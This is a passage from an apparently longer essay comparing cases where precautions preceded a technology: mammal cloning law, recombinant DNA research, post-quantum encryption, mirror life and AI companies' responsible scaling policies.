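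The *AI 2027* scenario described AI automating its own development within about two years. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. AI also sped up research less than predicted, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. AI Futures Project was grading its own scenario, and it had moved its timelines later during 2025.

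In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence published ten forecasts about what AI would do that year. In each of five areas, it gave an easier task about an 80% chance and a harder one about a 20% chance. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored the forecasts in August. AI was well ahead in mathematics, with perfect marks at the year's Olympiad. It had also solved so many open problems that the author considered one of the 20% forecasts, for a paper fit for a leading journal, beaten "in spirit". But there was no clear example of AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, one of the 80% forecasts, and planning a wedding remained far off.

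The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts from 2018 to 2025: 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Someone who had rejected all of them would have been fully right a third of the time. Even in a fast-moving field, people are often right to doubt a particular forecast, but this is different from doubting that the field will eventually succeed.

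### Cloning mammals and British embryo law

In cloning research, a sound experiment led to a mistaken claim of impossibility. In December 1984 the biologists James McGrath and Davor Solter reported in *Science* that they had removed the nucleus, which holds most of a cell's DNA, from fertilised mouse eggs and replaced it with one from an older embryo. Few of the eggs developed when the new nucleus came from a two-cell embryo, and none developed far when it came from a later stage. They wrote that the results suggested cloning mammals by simple nuclear transfer was "biologically impossible".

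McGrath and Solter had good reason to doubt that mammals could be cloned. Two other scientists had reported cloning mice in 1981, and nobody had managed to repeat it. But McGrath and Solter had tested only one species and one type of egg. In 1986 Steen Willadsen reported producing lambs by putting nuclei from eight-cell sheep embryos into unfertilised eggs. Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues in Scotland then used cells from an adult ewe's udder, starving the cells so that they stopped dividing. They got one lamb, Dolly, from 277 reconstructed eggs. She was born in July 1996 and announced the following February.

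Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", and prohibited replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell with a nucleus from another person or embryo. Dolly's creators had replaced the nucleus of an unfertilised egg, which was not an embryo, and never fertilised it. The ProLife Alliance, which opposed research on embryos, argued in court that the act therefore did not cover human embryos made this way, and a High Court judge agreed on 15 November 2001.

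This apparently left human cloning unregulated while an Italian fertility doctor, Severino Antinori, was publicly saying that he intended to clone a person. Parliament rushed through the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which became law on 4 December, 19 days after the judgment. It made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created without fertilisation. The Court of Appeal overturned the judgment in January 2002, and the House of Lords confirmed in 2003 that the 1990 act had covered such embryos all along.

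Disbelief explains only part of this gap, because the drafters seem to have misjudged how cloning would work more than whether it was possible. The House of Lords judges accepted that Parliament had not foreseen the method, and lawmakers who had expected it would hardly have defined an embryo by fertilisation. But Parliament took cloning seriously enough to ban the version it had in mind. The Warnock committee, whose report led to the act, had discussed cloning, replacing nuclei and embryos that develop without fertilisation. Its report came out in July 1984, five months before McGrath and Solter's paper, so the paper cannot have influenced it. By 1990, Willadsen's lambs had been public knowledge for four years.

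Disbelief also cannot explain why the gap stayed open after Dolly. Ministers and the regulator thought the existing act could be read to cover the new method, and they left the question to the courts for more than four years. Official advisers had suggested an explicit ban in 1998. The delay did no known harm, because nobody is known to have cloned a person and Parliament could pass a ban in under three weeks. Few other precautions can be put in place so quickly. In 2008 Parliament replaced the emergency law and widened the definition of an embryo to include those made without fertilisation, so the rules no longer depended on guessing the method correctly.

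## Cases in which precaution came before the technology

Most safeguards take longer to put in place than Parliament's ban on human cloning did. Scientists, governments and companies have sometimes started work on them before knowing whether a danger was real or when it would arrive. These cases help show how much disbelief in a technology affects early investment in safety.

### Recombinant DNA

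In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join genes from a monkey virus called SV40 to genes from bacteria. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Robert Pollack, a microbiologist on Long Island, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg. He pointed out that SV40 made human cells in the laboratory resemble tumour cells, and that the bacterium *E. coli*, which might end up carrying the virus's genes, lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other scientists and that autumn postponed the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he could not say with certainty that he and his staff were safe.

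Organised action came two years later, after the technique had clearly begun to work. At a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, the biochemist Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that made it easy to splice DNA from different sources. Someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The next morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. This fits the first link in the chain, because concern spread once people could see that the technique was feasible, even though nobody had evidence that it did any harm.

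The academy turned to Berg, and in July 1974 he, Baltimore and nine other colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The group wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay some worthwhile research. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, report that everyone observed the pause.

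Time's *Doomsday* compared the pause to the physicists' attempt at secrecy in 1939, which failed because Joliot-Curie refused to cooperate. Berg's request was easier to accept than Szilard's, which was for physicists to withhold discoveries they had already made, with no date for publishing them. A biologist who joined the 1974 pause gave up only a head start, and lost nothing to rivals who also joined. The letter also proposed an international meeting early the next year, so the pause had a likely end date.

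About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, held that meeting at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The experiments that might be dangerous were also the ones most likely to show whether there was any danger. To get around this, the biologist Sydney Brenner promoted using bacteria and viruses so weakened that they could not survive outside a laboratory. On the last morning the participants agreed to resume work with safeguards. Four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the letter calling for the pause.

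*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that containment match the estimated risk, start out strict and change as people learned more. It also recommended postponing a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The scientists had motives for agreeing besides belief in the hazard. The evening before the vote, a panel of lawyers had warned them about lawsuits and government regulation, and Fredrickson writes that this strengthened their resolve to show that they could finish what they had started.

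Fredrickson was then the incoming director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and he issued the American guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks, protective clothing and exit showers. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines originally bound only research that the NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The NIH supported most of the research, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its funding. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least twelve bills in Congress to regulate the work between 1976 and 1979, none of which passed.

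The NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA experiments starting in January 1979. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had done millions of these experiments without incident, and that the people who had seen no risk at all had been right. Strict rules could have explained the lack of accidents, but by 1995 most of the experiments were unregulated and good high schools were teaching them, so the danger must have been small from the start.

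Some laboratories had therefore paid for containment they did not need, and two types of experiment had stopped for about seven months. Berg and Singer thought scientists benefited in the long run because their caution helped prevent restrictive laws. But the moratorium may also have caused much of the alarm that led to the bills. In a 1977 interview quoted in Distillations, Berg said that speaking out had been right at the time, but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to decide again.

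Nobody at Asilomar doubted that the technique worked. The people who opposed the rules thought it was harmless, so the case provides little evidence about how disbelief in a technology affects precaution. It does show that researchers can take precautions against an unproven harm when they are the ones doing the work and lose little by stopping.

### The search for quantum-resistant encryption

Doubts about quantum computers were once closer to the kind Szilard faced. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that most of the world uses. Chen, Jordan and colleagues (2016), in *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography*, recall that many leading experts thought such a machine could never work, because quantum states are fragile and errors would build up. In the late 1990s theorists proved that if each step's error rate is below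 a certain threshold, the machine can correct its errors as it goes and run for as long as necessary. By 2016 many scientists thought that building a large quantum computer was only a very hard engineering problem.

Chen and colleagues worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets encryption standards for American civilian agencies. Some experts they cited expected code-breaking machines within about 20 years. Putting the existing public-key systems in place had taken almost 20 years, so Chen and colleagues concluded that work on replacements had to begin "regardless of whether we can estimate the exact time" of the machines' arrival. Mosca's inequality leads to the same advice.

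Even so, NIST started its programme 22 years after Shor's discovery, when most experts no longer doubted that quantum computers were possible. The cryptographer David Wong noted at the time, in *NIST and Quantum Computers*, that some people still said the machines would never work, but these sceptics were no longer setting policy. Academic cryptographers had already been holding regular conferences on quantum-resistant cryptography since 2006. The NIST programme is good evidence that a government can prepare for a technology without knowing when it will arrive, but weaker evidence that a government will prepare when its advisers call the technology impossible.

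NIST invited proposals for quantum-resistant encryption and signature schemes at the end of 2016, accepted 69 for study and published its first three standards in August 2024. The long search gave researchers time to find weak schemes. In 2022 they used ordinary computers to break two, Rainbow and SIKE, that had survived several rounds of the competition. Chen and colleagues had written in 2016 that nobody had studied the mathematics behind schemes like SIKE enough to have much confidence in their security, and that attackers had already broken many schemes of Rainbow's type. If NIST had waited for a quantum computer and then chosen in a hurry, it might have picked Rainbow or SIKE.

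Governments have since set deadlines for replacing cryptography that quantum computers could break. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, and until the end of 2031 to replace digital signatures. *Trump Quantum Orders Set 2031 Deadline, Cite 'Harvest Now' Threat* (Kim, 2026) reports that the previous target was 2035. Key exchange comes first because eavesdroppers can already store messages to read later, whereas nobody can forge a signature until a capable quantum computer exists.

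*NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) lists milestones between 2028 and 2030 in Canada, Australia, Japan and Britain, and says that Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft aim to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography by 2029. NIST warned in October 2026 that the American deadlines "leave little margin". If agencies meet them, they will finish nearly 16 years after NIST's 2016 report.

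### A shrinking estimate

Meanwhile, the estimated size of a code-breaking quantum computer has fallen. Engineers measure size in physical qubits, the computer's basic hardware units. The figures below come from titles and summaries collected in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) and *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), and from Google's *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026). RSA-2048 and 256-bit elliptic curves are two widely used kinds of public-key encryption.

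| Published | Encryption attacked | Physical qubits needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2021 | RSA-2048 | 13,436, plus a quantum memory | 177 days |
| 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 20,000 trapped ions | 26 days |
| October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 "cat" qubits | 3.14 days |

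The rows assume different hardware. The 2021 estimate shows that a small machine could already work in theory if the attacker was willing to wait and had a memory that nobody had built. The 2019 and 2025 figures are the fairest comparison because they assume similar machines. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts the largest machines of mid-2026 at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits. The 2019 method needs about 18,000 times as many qubits as a 1,100-qubit machine has, and the 2025 method needs about 900 times as many.

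That whole improvement came from better algorithms and error correction, so a government that watched only the hardware would have missed it. The Google attack still needs about 1,200 error-corrected qubits, while the best experiments have demonstrated around a hundred.

Babbush and colleagues thought progress had reached the point where researchers should stop publishing the details of such attacks. They released their estimate but kept the method secret, and published a zero-knowledge proof that let others check the estimate without learning the method. This improved on what Szilard attempted, because it warned defenders without showing attackers what to do. But secrecy was again hard to maintain. In June, three months later, an independent group openly published a method that needed similar computing resources for the central step, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography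 in industrial applications* (2026).

### Why organisations are slow to switch

In a 2024 survey that Mosca co-wrote, 32 specialists' answers implied a 19% to 34% chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years. Most organisations have done little to prepare for one. In a 2025 poll of more than 2,600 technology and security professionals by ISACA, an association for the field, 62% were worried that quantum computers would break today's internet encryption, but only 5% said the subject was a high near-term priority for their organisation.

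If the respondents were typical, the usual problem is that people worry about the machine but don't budget for it, rather than that they think it is impossible. The failure is therefore in the second link, from worry to spending. The poll does not show why, but specialists describe mostly practical obstacles. In 2024 the US government estimated that switching its own civilian systems would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years. Chen and colleagues had expected larger keys to force changes in internet protocols, and in its 2026 guidance NIST urges agencies to check their suppliers' encryption as well as their own.

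Cryptocurrencies are an extreme case. Babbush and colleagues say that replacements for the vulnerable signatures exist and that some smaller currencies already use them. For the others, the main obstacles are higher running costs and the difficulty of getting a scattered community to agree. Past proposals to make Bitcoin's network carry more data have split its users. More than 1.7 million bitcoins are secured by an old type of lock that exposes their public keys. Nobody can move the ones whose owners have lost the private keys, so those coins will stay vulnerable even if everyone becomes convinced of the threat.

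Quantum-resistant key exchange has been adopted quickly where a few companies control both ends of a connection. By late 2025 Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported that more than half of the human traffic it handled used it. Browser makers had switched it on by default, so most users never had to form an opinion about quantum computers. The fix for the TLS 1.0 flaw also required changes at both ends, but it was not widely adopted until a working attack appeared years later.

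Doubt that the machine will arrive may still play some part. A manager who says "too expensive" may mean "too expensive for something I don't expect to happen". An interviewer could tell which is meant only by asking what the manager would pay if the machine were certain to arrive in 2032.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life uses the same forms, and a mirror organism would be built from the opposite ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and said that nobody should create them unless strong evidence showed they would be safe. Several of the scientists had research of their own that this restriction could affect, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who had been working towards a mirror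 cell and gave the project up.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will government agencies in the U.S., EU, or UK classify mirror biology* (2025) describes the technology as at least ten years away. *Mirror Life*, a sceptical essay, points out that scientists cannot yet build even an ordinary cell from scratch, so a mirror cell is even further off. People used similar arguments as a reason to do nothing about atomic energy and computer viruses, but those who warned about mirror biology agreed that it was distant and issued their warning anyway.

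Experts and institutions quickly issued statements. ECOticias reports that nearly 100 experts signed an appeal in February 2025, at a meeting marking the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, and that scientists met again that year in Paris and Manchester. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In October the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, followed, after more discussion, by regulation of the key enabling technologies. The World Health Organization published *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) in February. In March, the United Nations' scientific advisers concluded that the ability to create mirror life is growing, according to BBC Science Focus.

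Rules have come more slowly. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main public research funder simply added mirror biology to the topics listed in its guidance on research that people might misuse. The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady told the magazine he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium at once. In 2026 diplomats and scientists were still discussing when to start governing a technology "whose risks are serious in theory but distant in practice", as GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) puts it.

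This is the clearest counterexample to the first link. Specialists became very concerned even though they thought the technology was at least a decade away and might never work. But it is easy to sign an appeal or give up something that does not exist. Mirror-image molecules would be harder to give up because they are useful in drug research, and people who agree about the danger still disagree about how much of the work leading towards a mirror cell to restrict.

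### Commitments that need no date

Some AI companies have tried to avoid the argument about timelines by promising that, if tests show a model has a certain dangerous ability, they will have specific safeguards in place before they go further. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and now works at Anthropic (2026), explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to push companies to work on safeguards urgently, since they could not proceed without them.

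Such a conditional commitment appeals to sceptics because they expect never to have to act on it. In the prison example, a minister who is sure that the device is impossible and a colleague who expects it next year could both sign a promise to fit new locks before anyone is allowed to sell the device.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy had its first real test in May 2025. The company had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would give significant help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, but it could not rule it out, so it released the model with stronger protection against misuse and theft. A policy that required proof of danger would have left the model with weaker safeguards while testing continued.

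The promise also became weaker when Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version on 24 February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the company no longer commits to holding back a potentially unsafe model if a competitor has already released one. In the LessWrong comments on the announcement, one reader recalls Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. GovAI thinks that, on balance, an honest statement of a company's limits is better than a promise it won't keep, but fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse. The new version added regular risk reports, a safety roadmap and outside review, all of which remain in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July.

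Lead time is a deeper difficulty. A conditional commitment specifies what a company must have ready, but the work may take too long if it begins only when tests reveal a dangerous ability. Suppose a safeguard takes 24 months to build, and tests reveal the ability six months before the planned release. The company must then delay the release by 18 months or go ahead without the safeguard. Starting work two years before the tests would avoid the delay, but the company would still have to guess when the ability would appear. A 2024 RAND study of how to stop the theft of AI models concluded that defences against the most capable states were not yet possible and would probably need government help, so no company can promise them on short notice.

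When a safeguard is late, the promise depends on waiting, which is a serious disadvantage if rivals carry on. The clause about competitors therefore matters more than it may seem to, because it weakens the commitment exactly when the warning has turned out to be too short.

### Cost, warnings and deadlines

| Case | What was in doubt | Who gave the warning | Deadline | Who stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
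| Recombinant DNA | Harm | Researchers in the field | Meeting planned for early 1975 | The same researchers, for a few months |
| Quantum-resistant encryption | Date | Cryptographers and standards officials | 2030 and 2031 for major US systems | Everyone who has to pay for the change |
| Mirror life | Date and feasibility | Scientists, some working towards it | None | Almost nobody yet |
| AI companies' commitments | Date | Safety researchers and the companies | None, only a test result | The companies and their investors |

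In all four cases, the people who gave the warning had technical standing, and some of them would be burdened by acting on it. That made them hard to dismiss as ignorant or as rivals. Drexler had neither advantage. Chemists did not regard him as one of their own, and he wanted the government to fund the technology he was warning about. Technical standing is not enough by itself, since Szilard had it as a physicist and still could not get £2,000.

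Encryption is the only case in which people are spending large sums to guard against a danger that nobody has yet seen. The attack is known, a replacement is available, and no industry depends on keeping the old encryption. Governments could therefore turn a vague worry into a deadline and a list of systems, although Gayton (2026), in *Post-quantum regulations converge on 2030*, notes that Australia, the European Union and the United States have set different priorities for what to change.

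These cases were chosen because someone took precautions, so they cannot show how often doubt prevents precaution. They do suggest that cost and competition can weaken precautions after people accept that a technology is feasible. Calls to restrict mirror life research have met relatively little opposition so far, partly because no company sells anything that depends on mirror life. Opposition will be much stronger if a profitable drug ever requires one of the steps toward creating it, and by then some of the people arguing for restrictions may own shares in the company that sells the drug.
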